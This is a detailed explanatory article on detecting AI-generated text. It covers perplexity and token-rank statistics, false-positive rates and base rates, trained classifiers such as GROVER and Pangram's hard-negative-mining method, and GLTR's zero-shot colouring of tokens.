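# Detecting AI-Generated Text with Trained Classifiers and with Zero-Shot Probability Tests

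## What does a text detector measure, and how is it judged?

Detecting AI-generated text means deciding from a passage alone whether a person or a language model wrote it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, model-written prose has appeared in journal submissions, job applications and university admissions essays, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, and people who read such documents often want to know who or what wrote them. A detector is a program that takes in a passage and returns a score, a number meant to be higher for model text than for human text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the task as an inverse problem, in which one must reason backward from the finished text to the process that produced it, without being able to question the writer.

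Detectors compute the score in two main ways. Some use a classifier trained on texts of known origin. Others need no such training and use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words in the passage.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The generating program picks one word, adds it to the end of the text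 and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay.

How the program picks each token matters a good deal for detection. It could always take the most probable token, called greedy decoding, but the result is generic and repetitive. It could instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Each odd token in the tail of the distribution is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences.

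Most systems therefore sample from an adjusted distribution. The program can divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02; at 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95 and the procedure is nearly greedy. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so *k* = 2 leaves "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the toy example keeps three words, because the first two add up to only 0.77. Unlike top-k sampling with a fixed *k*, top-p sampling keeps more tokens when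 many continuations are plausible and fewer when few are.

### Log-probability, perplexity and rank

The same machinery also works on text that already exists. One feeds a finished passage to a language model and records, at each position, how probable the model made the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The dog chased the postman", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) figures:

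| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Log-probability | Token rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1 |
| dog | 0.02 | −3.91 | 9 |
| chased | 0.05 | −3.00 | 4 |
| the | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 |
| postman | 0.01 | −4.61 | 15 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, one in a million. For a text of several hundred words, the product is extremely small, so in practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of this sentence is the sum of the third column, −13.8. A higher value (closer to zero) means the sentence is more predictable.

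Every extra word pushes that total down, which would make long texts look less predictable than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect and gives an average of −2.76 here. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it) )

The example's perplexity is about 15.8, which means the model's prediction at each step was roughly as uncertain as a choice among sixteen equally likely words. Token rank, a cruder measure, is the actual word's position in the model's list of candidates, sorted from most to least probable. If "postman" is replaced with "cat", which has a probability of 0.30 and rank 1, perplexity falls to about 8.0. These statistics are noisy on short texts because a single word can change them this much.

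All three figures depend on both the text and the model that scored it. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens.

Model text does not always have lower perplexity than human text. Holtzman and colleagues tested a closely related question with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each of several sampling settings, then used the same model to compute the passages' perplexity.

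| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| Human writing | 12.38 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 |
| Unadjusted random sampling | 22.73 |

A rule that flags low perplexity would do well against the first few rows. It would barely distinguish top-p text from human text, and with unadjusted sampling it would tend to flag the human text instead, since the human text is more predictable there. GPT-2 is long obsolete and the exact values do not carry over to current models, but the dependence on sampling does. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) still lists temperature and top-k among the things that alter a text's statistical footprint and can make detection harder. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture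 that people do not write the most probable text because speakers avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary prose keeps shifting to less probable but more informative words.

### Two families of detector

A trained detector, or supervised detector, is a classifier fitted to examples labelled human or model. Developers usually start with a pretrained network such as RoBERTa, which converts text into numerical representations rather than generating text, and train it further on the labelled examples until it separates the two classes. They don't have to specify in advance which features of the prose matter. The network has one output for "human" and one for "model", and the difference between them can serve as the score, as in the detectors that David (2026) built for the thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*. Such classifiers do very well on text that resembles their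 training data, but someone must collect that data. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, also object that the classifiers tend to overfit to the topics they trained on and need retraining for each new model.

A zero-shot detector scores a passage using the probabilities from an existing language model, without training a classifier. This scoring model may or may not be the source model that generated the text. The simplest version flags any passage whose average log-probability per token is above a cut-off. GLTR, a tool from 2019, uses token ranks, and DetectGPT compares a passage with slightly rewritten versions of itself.

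Trained detectors learn their scoring rule from labelled text, while zero-shot detectors in practice use it only to set a decision threshold. Mitchell and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that they assume no access to human or generated samples, but their algorithm takes the threshold as an input, so someone still has to choose it. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *C-ReD*, a benchmark for Chinese, that zero-shot methods typically use labelled data for calibration.

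Detection is white-box if the detector can obtain the source model's token probabilities, even without access to the model's weights or architecture, and black-box if it cannot, as with a commercial model that returns only text. Watermarking is a different method, in which the model's developer plants a detectable signal in the text as the model generates it.

### Thresholds and error rates

A detector flags every text that scores above a threshold. Suppose four human texts score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four model texts score 4, 5, 7 and 8. With the threshold at 3.5, the detector flags all four model texts and one of the human texts. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses two of the model texts.

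For a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of model texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. At a threshold of 3.5, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 25%. At 6.5, the TPR is 50% and the FPR is 0%. No threshold in this example gives a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, because the scores of the human and model texts overlap.

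Better scoring can reduce an overlap, but only down to a limit. Schnell sets out the standard result for the case where human and model texts are equally common and the exact probability of every text under each source is known. The lowest average error any detector can then reach is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector errs on 5% of texts. A longer passage may contain more evidence and so increase TV, but for ordinary prose it would be bold to claim that no human could have written a given essay.

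Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen model text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means every model text scores higher than every human text. The eight invented scores form sixteen human–model pairs, and the model text scores higher in fourteen of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

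The AUROC is a limited guide to practical use because it gives equal weight to the whole curve, including false-positive rates (FPRs) that no school or publisher would tolerate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) makes this point and proposes a weighted version in which the weight has halved at an FPR of 5%. A detector can rank most pairs correctly and still give a few human texts some of its highest scores. Avoiding those false positives then requires a threshold so high that hardly any model text exceeds it. David found this pattern with recent models.

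The usual remedy is to fix the FPR first and then report the TPR. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of model text a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of human texts. Setting the threshold requires only human writing, because the FPR doesn't depend on model text. The researcher scores a large pool of human texts and sets the threshold so that 1% of the scores lie above it. The pool has to be large because, with 500 human texts, a 1% rate rests on five documents and a 0.1% rate on half of one. David used pools of millions of documents for this reason, and argues that many published results at low FPR come from samples too small to support them.

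### Why a low false-positive rate matters

Take 10,000 essays, of which a language model wrote 10%, and a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 model essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Ten flags in eleven are right. Now suppose that only 2% of the essays are model-written. The same detector flags 180 of the 200 model essays and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, and more than a third of its flags land on people who wrote their own work. An FPR of 5%, which may not sound much worse, changes the picture again:

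| Share of essays that are model-written | FPR | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, the share of texts that are model-written, then the share of flags that are correct is TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, human texts far outnumber model-written ones, so the result depends mostly on the FPR. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% in the 2% case would leave about ten wrong flags and 180 correct ones.

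Base rates vary widely and can change quickly. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could make real use of ChatGPT, it flagged almost no essays as mainly AI-written, which also suggests a low FPR on this kind of writing. By the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay, although the programme forbade the use of AI. Isley and colleagues think the true figure is higher, since developers usually calibrate commercial detectors to raise few false alarms at the expense of more misses. Because the base rate rose, a flag on a 2025 essay is much stronger evidence of AI writing than it would have been in 2020.

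The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per essay or per applicant. Each applicant submitted five essays. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays, and its errors were independent, about 4.9% of applicants who wrote all five themselves would have at least one flagged.

This is also why readers should not take a display of "98% AI-generated" to mean a 98% probability that a model wrote the text. Schnell lists other possible meanings, including a rescaled score, a percentile in some reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that look AI-like. Even a true probability would assume some base rate of AI-written text, perhaps the even split of a test collection, which may differ from the rate in the instructor's classroom.

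A detector's error rates may not hold for text unlike the text they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference in topic, genre or source model between the text a detector was built on and the text it is used on. It can change both the TPR and the FPR even when the threshold stays the same. If a detector has a 1% FPR on news articles, someone who wants to use it on chemistry homework has to measure the FPR again on that homework.

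## How does a trained detector learn to recognise model text?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until labelled model text scores higher than labelled human text. The network will use any difference that helps separate the two sets of examples, even one unrelated to who wrote them, so developers have to choose the examples carefully.

### From labelled text to a score

The developer first collects human writing, preferably from before language models came into wide use, because a model-written text labelled "human" would teach the network to classify model text as human. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe the detector sold by their company, Pangram Labs. All the human documents in its training data date from 2021 or earlier. The developer then has one or more language models write the other half of the examples.

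Next, a pretrained transformer encodes each passage. A transformer is a network of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent a token using the tokens around it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words in large amounts of text, so they carry a good deal of information about grammar, topic and style before being trained as detectors. In the base version of BERT, a special marker goes in front of the passage. After twelve layers, the marker is represented by a list of 768 numbers, *h*, which the detector uses as its summary of the whole passage.

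The classification head is a small layer on top of the encoder. It multiplies the numbers in *h* by a set of weights and adds up the results, once for "human" and once for "model". If *z* is the "model" score minus the "human" score, softmax gives the probability of "model" as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

At the start of training the head's weights are random and so are its answers. The cross-entropy loss measures how bad they are:

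L = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

N is the number of passages, pᵢ is the probability the detector assigns to "model" for passage *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if a model wrote the passage and 0 if a person did. One of the two terms is therefore always zero. A model text with *p* = 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, and one with *p* = 0.5 contributes 0.69. A human text with *p* = 0.99 contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

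The training program takes a small batch of passages, works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. For a single passage, the slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*. A human text that the network scores at 0.95 therefore has a slope of 0.95 and changes the weights a lot, while one scored at 0.001 has almost no effect.

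After training, the developer has to set a threshold. Many programs flag everything above *p* = 0.5, but training doesn't tie that number to a particular false-positive rate. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, two multilingual encoders trained on Kazakh text ranked the test passages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, yet at the default threshold of 0.5 they flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of the human passages. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold on human texts held out of training. The threshold for *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical and scientific papers, was set this way for a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 human passages.

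### Training the head alone or the whole network

The developer can freeze the encoder and train only the head. With BERT's base version, this means fitting 1,538 weights while the encoder's 110 million stay fixed. Because each passage's *h* never changes, the program can compute it once and store it, and training the head is ordinary logistic regression. The detector can use only the information that pretraining already captured in *h*.

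In full fine-tuning, the training program also adjusts the weights inside the encoder, usually in very small steps to preserve what the encoder has learned. This changes the list *h*, and differences that were weak or mixed together in the pretrained network can become easy for the head to detect. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of this method (RoBERTa, one linear head, cross-entropy and every layer trained). The resulting detector matched or beat several specialised detectors on those detectors' own benchmarks.

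Much of the signal is present before any fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) took 7,500 texts for each of six source models, half of them written by humans, and fitted a linear classifier to 9,216 values from the twelve layers of a frozen BERT. Accuracy ranged from 90.5% for Cohere's Command model to 98.8% for GPT-4. When they kept only the 45 to 62 values that their selection procedure picked most consistently, accuracy was still between 86.5% and 97.2%. Each classifier was trained and tested on text from the same source model, which is easier than detecting text from a model not seen in training.

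*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with training only a head on a frozen encoder, using the same data, and found that full fine-tuning did better on four of five network architectures. On text from source models absent from training, the frozen encoder with a trained head had an AUROC of 0.752, and the fully fine-tuned detector had 0.831. Since chance is 0.5, the frozen encoder already provided about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. Smirnov interprets this to mean that fine-tuning mostly amplifies the encoder's existing representation of how predictable a text is, and that much of what else it adds is specific to the source models in the training set.

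The size of the encoder can matter more than how much of it is trained. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared linear classifiers trained on a frozen Llama-3-8B, a generative model from Meta, with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. With 1,500 training texts per test, the frozen Llama had an AUROC of 0.993 on GPT-4 text, compared with RoBERTa's 0.967, and 0.978 on model-written summaries, compared with 0.933. It came close to its best results with 100 examples or fewer. But Llama-3-8B has about 64 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, so the comparison doesn't show whether freezing an encoder is better than fine-tuning it.

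### GROVER and the claim that the generator is the best defence

The basic method already existed in 2019, when the concern was mass-produced fake news. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built GROVER, a model that could write a whole news article to fit a given headline, date, author and outlet (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). They trained it in three sizes on 120 gigabytes of news, then adapted it to detect its own output.

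To turn the generator into a detector, they put a marker at the end of each article, where a left-to-right model has processed all the preceding text, and fed the marker's final representation to a linear layer that predicted "human" or "machine". They then fine-tuned the model with cross-entropy on 10,000 articles, 5,000 per label, and kept another 2,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. They started the detector from iteration 700,000 of the generator's training run, instead of iteration 800,000, so that it would not be an exact copy of the generator.

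For each pairing of generator and detector, the reported test accuracy is for whichever of six top-p settings produced the text that was hardest to detect in validation. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on the 124M generator | Accuracy on the 355M generator | Accuracy on the 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROVER-Mega | 1.5B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| GROVER-Large | 355M | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
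| BERT-Large | 340M | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| GROVER-Base | 124M | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 82.0% | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 81.8% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| FastText (counts of short word sequences) | 11M | 70.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% |

Every detector was less accurate against larger generators. Zellers and colleagues found that GROVER was the best detector of its own text, at 92% accuracy, and concluded that developers should release strong generators publicly.

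The 92% figure somewhat overstates the support for the claim, because it comes from a detector more than four times the size of any rival. When both detectors have 355 million parameters, the lead over GPT-2 on the largest generator's text is about nine points, and at 124 million it is under four. That is still a real advantage, and familiarity with news can't fully explain it, since the researchers also gave BERT extra pretraining on their news collection.

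A detector can learn to recognise model text from the way top-p sampling cuts off the tail of improbable tokens. With *p* = 0.96, the generator never picks a token from the least likely 4% of its probability distribution. Human writers have no such limit. If they choose tokens from that tail about 4% of the time, the chance that a 200-token human article contains none is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about one in 3,500. The absence of these tokens is therefore strong evidence that a machine wrote the text, provided the detector can tell where the tail begins. A model closely related to the generator is well placed to do so, while BERT has learned rather different token probabilities.

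GROVER's articles were still detectable when it sampled without a cut-off. It had trained only on human text, so its small errors accumulated and each article drifted further from human prose as it went on. Detection was hardest with an intermediate cut-off, at *p* of roughly 0.94 to 0.98.

All this assumes that the defender has thousands of articles from the generator they want to detect. Zellers and colleagues also trained the detector with only a few articles from the largest GROVER model, and accuracy stayed around 50%. When they filled the rest of the training set with articles from the 355-million-parameter version, accuracy rose to about 78%, so text from a weaker version of the generator is a useful but limited substitute.

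### OpenAI's detector for GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the detectors that the company built during that period.

The earliest trained detector for GPT-2 text was a logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Its accuracy depended on both the size of the model and the sampling method. On text sampled at temperature 1, it was 88% accurate for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 74% for the largest (1.5 billion). With top-k sampling (*k* = 40), these figures rose to 97% and 93%.

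OpenAI released a detector with the largest GPT-2, and later researchers used it for years as a standard baseline. The detector was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, with versions of 125 million and 356 million parameters, and it identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. To test how well this result generalized, OpenAI trained versions of the detector on text from each of the four GPT-2 sizes under three sampling methods, then tested them on all twelve combinations. Each test used 5,000 human web texts and 5,000 generated ones, 510 tokens long.

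Top-p text was the hardest to classify, but detectors trained on it also did well on text from the other sampling methods. Detectors trained on the output of a large GPT-2 model also worked on text from smaller ones, but training on a small model's output hurt performance on text from larger ones. A plausible reason is that a small model makes cruder errors, so a detector can learn to recognise its text without learning subtler differences.

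Accuracy also depended on passage length, and passed 90% at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words. Training on passages of varying length considerably improved accuracy on short ones.

In OpenAI's experiments, RoBERTa consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equal size fine-tuned for the same task, whereas GROVER had beaten BERT at detecting its own text. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa gains from reading each word with the context on both sides, while a generator sees only what came before. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the genre and the encoder (RoBERTa is a stronger network than BERT), so neither isolates the cause. Still, a generator is not always the best detector of its own text. This helps anyone trying to detect text from a commercial model with secret weights, because samples of its output are enough to train a detector.

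### What a classifier learns from different sampling methods

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) examined why sampling matters so much. They used one generator, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and one collection of human web text, and varied only the sampling method, using top-k with *k* = 40, top-p with *p* = 0.96, or unadjusted random sampling. Each training set began with 250,000 generated passages and 250,000 human ones. They fine-tuned a separate BERT-Large on each set, plus one on a mixture, and tested every classifier on 192-token passages of all three kinds of text.

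| Trained on | Accuracy on top-k text | Accuracy on top-p text | Accuracy on unadjusted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Top-p | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Unadjusted sampling | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mixture | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

The classifier trained on top-k text did worse than chance on unadjusted samples, apparently because it had learned to associate common words with machine text. Top-k sampling with *k* = 40 does overuse common words. The 500 most frequent opening tokens made up about 80% of all openings in top-k text, while the same share took at least 1,100 tokens in human writing and in text from the other sampling methods. A logistic regression on word counts alone identified top-k text with 79% accuracy, but was only about 60% accurate on text from the other methods. Unadjusted sampling produces more improbable words than people do,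 as Holtzman's perplexity figures for GPT-2 showed, so a detector trained on top-k text tends to label unadjusted samples as human.

Human readers, unlike classifiers, had the most trouble with top-k text. University students who had first gone through ten examples together were right 64% of the time on top-k text, 71% on unadjusted samples and 77% on top-p text. Top-k sampling removes the odd word choices that people notice, which distorts the word frequencies that a classifier can count.

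Ippolito and colleagues also found a shortcut, a feature that separates the training examples without being a general sign of machine authorship. When a model generates text without a prompt, top-k sampling with k set to 40 always picks the first token from the same forty. A classifier that saw only two tokens of each passage was right about 90% of the time. When the researchers began each generated passage with one token of human text, accuracy on two tokens fell to about 65%.

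The human half of the data can also contain shortcuts. The GLTR paper reported an AUROC of 0.87 for a simple classifier based on token ranks, but Ippolito and colleagues got only 0.52 to 0.56 with the same features. They attributed the gap to the human texts, since GLTR's came from children's books, scientific abstracts and newspapers, while theirs resembled the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. If the human and generated examples differ in genre, a classifier may be partly recognising genre rather than model text.

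### Mirrors and hard examples

In Pangram's published method, Emi and Spero try to remove such shortcuts from the training data by having a language model write a "mirror" of each human document, on the same subject and of about the same length. For a product review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the star rating and the word count. For a student essay, the model proposes a title for the original, then writes a new essay under that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text for the model to continue, which makes the mirror's style closer to the original's and the pair harder to tell apart.

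Mirrored pairs discourage the network from relying on length or topic. Suppose the human reviews in a training set average 40 words and the generated ones 200. The network can classify most of them correctly from length alone, but it will then flag people who write long reviews. In a mirrored pair, the two texts are about equally long, so any weight the network puts on length shifts both scores by about the same amount. That helps on one text and hurts on the other, so training does little to reinforce it. Similarly, if the people wrote about plumbing and the model about self-improvement, the network could tell the texts apart by their subject words. When both write about the same plumber, those words don't help distinguish them.

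Mirroring controls only what the prompt specifies. A chatbot asked for an essay may begin with "Here is an essay", and a classifier would readily learn to rely on that line alone. Emi and Spero therefore adjust the prompts by hand for each kind of text and filter out the most obvious giveaways.

They had about 28 million human documents, four million of which they set aside for testing, but accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 training examples for each type of text and did not get above 98% even with 100,000 per type. Their explanation follows from the slope *p* − *y*. Most texts are easy, and after a short period of training the network scores them close to 0 or 1, so they contribute almost nothing to further training. Another million random product reviews would mostly be easy texts too.

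The answer was to go looking for hard ones, a technique from computer vision called hard negative mining ("negative" here means human text). The procedure runs in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on about 360,000 examples, human texts and mirrors together.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect texts that it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 of each type.
3. Write a mirror for each of these texts.
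4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, train again, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

The slope of the loss is 950 times as large for a human text that the classifier scores at 0.95 as for one it scores at 0.001, so each mined example corrects the weights far more than a random one. Mined texts also tend to be the kinds that produce false positives, such as formulaic reviews or encyclopaedia entries. Training on them lowers the scores of similar human texts outside the training set, which reduces the false positive rate.

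The mirrors keep that correction from going too far. If the developers added only the wrongly flagged human reviews, the network could learn to label every formulaic review as human, and it would then miss the machine-written ones. When the training data also includes a formulaic mirror of each of these reviews, the network has to learn some difference between the two other than formulaic style.

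In the company's own tests on human documents it had set aside, the average FPR fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and the FPR for Wikipedia articles fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. For email, which the researchers deliberately left out of training, the FPR fell from 6.60% to either zero or 0.8% (the report gives both figures). These results don't show whether the TPR also fell.

Mining also makes clean labels more important. It searches the human pool for the documents that look most like model text, so it would tend to select any model-written documents in that pool and train the network to label them as human. A cut-off date of 2021 for the pool guards against this, but it means the human examples grow older every year.

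*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes a later Pangram detector based on Mistral NeMo, a generative model with 12 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as RoBERTa-base. Like GROVER's detector, it feeds the representation of the last token to a linear head. Training leaves the original weights frozen and adjusts the head and small matrices added to the network's layers. This method, called LoRA, falls between training the head alone and full fine-tuning. Several versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemini generated the mirrors, and another round of mining followed the main training.

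The same paper extends matching to "humanizers", tools that rewrite model text to evade detectors. Masrour and colleagues ran both human documents and their mirrors through these tools and kept the original labels, so a rewritten human essay still counted as human. If they had rewritten only the model texts, the detector could have used the humanizer's traces as another shortcut for identifying model text.

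## What can token ranks and probabilities reveal without training?

All the detectors described so far learned from labelled examples, often hundreds of thousands of them. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) requires no such training. The tool, whose name stands for Giant Language model Test Room, runs a passage through an existing language model and colours each word according to how predictable it was. A human reader then decides whether the passage was machine-generated.

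GLTR relies on top-k sampling, low temperatures and similar adjustments favouring words that the model ranks highly. Human writers don't choose words that way, so their text should contain more lower-ranked words.

### GLTR's three tests

The public version of GLTR can use either BERT or the smallest GPT-2 model as its scoring model. With BERT, the tool hides one word at a time and predicts it from up to 30 words on each side.

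At each position GLTR computes the probability of the word that actually appears, that word's rank, and the entropy of the model's whole prediction. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ p(*w*) × log p(*w*), summed over every word *w* in the vocabulary

In the toy vocabulary from earlier, where four words had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy is 1.21. If one word had a probability of 0.97 and the other three had 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.17. Entropy depends only on the context, so it is the same whichever word the writer uses next. Gehrmann and colleagues expected generated text to have low entropy because its likely words form a familiar context, which makes the model more confident in its next prediction.

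GLTR colours a word green if it is among the model's ten most likely candidates, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. If the words in "The dog chased the postman" had ranks of 1, 9, 4, 1 and 15, the first four would be green and "postman" yellow. Readers can switch to a second colouring that compares each word's probability with the top candidate's (say, 0.01 for "postman" against 0.30 for "cat"). Hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions, and three histograms summarise the passage.

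Gehrmann and colleagues show the result for a well-known sample from the largest GPT-2, a fake news story about unicorns in the Andes. Nearly all of it is green or yellow, with very few red words and no purple ones. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract have far more red and purple. The scoring model was a much smaller relative of the source model, so the signal was still visible despite some mismatch between the two.

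The same difference appeared in a larger sample of 50 documents from each of six sources, three human and three automatic. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions were about 2.4 times as frequent in the human texts as in the generated ones. The human texts included such words even where the entropy was low and an obvious word was available. In their online introduction to the tool, Strobelt and Gehrmann write that the informative parts of a text almost always appear in red or purple, because surprising words convey the message.

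### Did the colours help readers?

Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on 35 students in a university language-processing course. Each student judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them, under a 90-second limit. Each set of five contained two GPT-2 passages sampled at a temperature of 0.7, two *New York Times* passages, and one article from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated system for reporting local sports and elections. The researchers randomly assigned texts to the two rounds.

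Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them. In the first round the students accepted 56% of the texts as real, although only 40% were, and Heliograf's texts fooled them more often than GPT-2's (69% against 51%). Some students also learned what to look for, noticing for example that the unicorn story keeps repeating the name Pérez and never replaces it with "he".

The improvement is large, but the design makes it hard to say how much came from the colours. Three in every five texts were generated, so a student who always answered "generated" would have scored 60%. The round with colours always came second, after practice and a tutorial, and no comparison group did both rounds without colours. Only 42% of the students said the interface had made them more accurate. The paper reports just the overall accuracy for the second round, so it is unclear how many human articles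 the students mistook for generated text.

Unaided readers did worse on the next generation of models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators were right 57.9% of the time on GPT-2 text and 49.9% of the time on GPT-3 text, the latter no better than guessing. *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) later tested GLTR's features on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Dolly, an open model. The researchers trained a classifier on the features, showed four annotators its verdicts with the supporting evidence, and asked whether each verdict was correct. The annotators were right on 57.3% of 96 examples, a sample too small to distinguish that result clearly from the 50% expected by chance. Their task was harder than the students' because the researchers had deliberately made half of the verdicts wrong. The evidence for a wrong verdict tends to be misleading, and a reader who simply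 trusted the evidence every time would score about 50%.

### Turning the colours into a score

A program can replace the reader by averaging each quantity over the passage and comparing the average with a threshold. The table does this for the postman sentence, using the earlier invented probabilities and new invented entropies. The last row shows the averages if "cat" replaces "postman".

| Word | Log-probability | Rank | Log of rank | Entropy |
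|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.61 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| dog | −3.91 | 9 | 2.20 | 5.0 |
| chased | −3.00 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.2 |
| the | −0.69 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| postman | −4.61 | 15 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| **Mean** | −2.76 | 6.0 | 1.26 | 3.6 |
| **Mean with "cat"** | −2.08 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 3.6 |

A higher mean log-probability, a lower mean rank and a lower mean log-rank each suggest that a model wrote the text. By all three measures, the "cat" version looks more machine-written. The entropy doesn't change, because the words before the last one are the same.

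Taking the logarithm of the rank stops one rare word from dominating the average. If the dog had chased someone called Bartholomew, and the name ranked 20,000th, the mean rank would jump from 6 to about 4,000, but the mean log-rank would rise only from 1.26 to 2.70. Mitchell and colleagues found log-rank a consistently better score than log-probability, though it requires the model's full list of candidates, which commercial services don't always provide.

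*DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) divides the mean log-probability by the mean log-rank and drops the minus sign to get a ratio called LRR. LRR tends to be higher for model text. It is 2.2 for the postman sentence and 2.9 for the "cat" version.

Researchers disagree about whether low or high entropy suggests that a model wrote a text. Mitchell and colleagues started from GLTR's hypothesis that generated text has low entropy, but they more often found high entropy, so they treated that as the sign of generated text.

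### Why sampling matters so much

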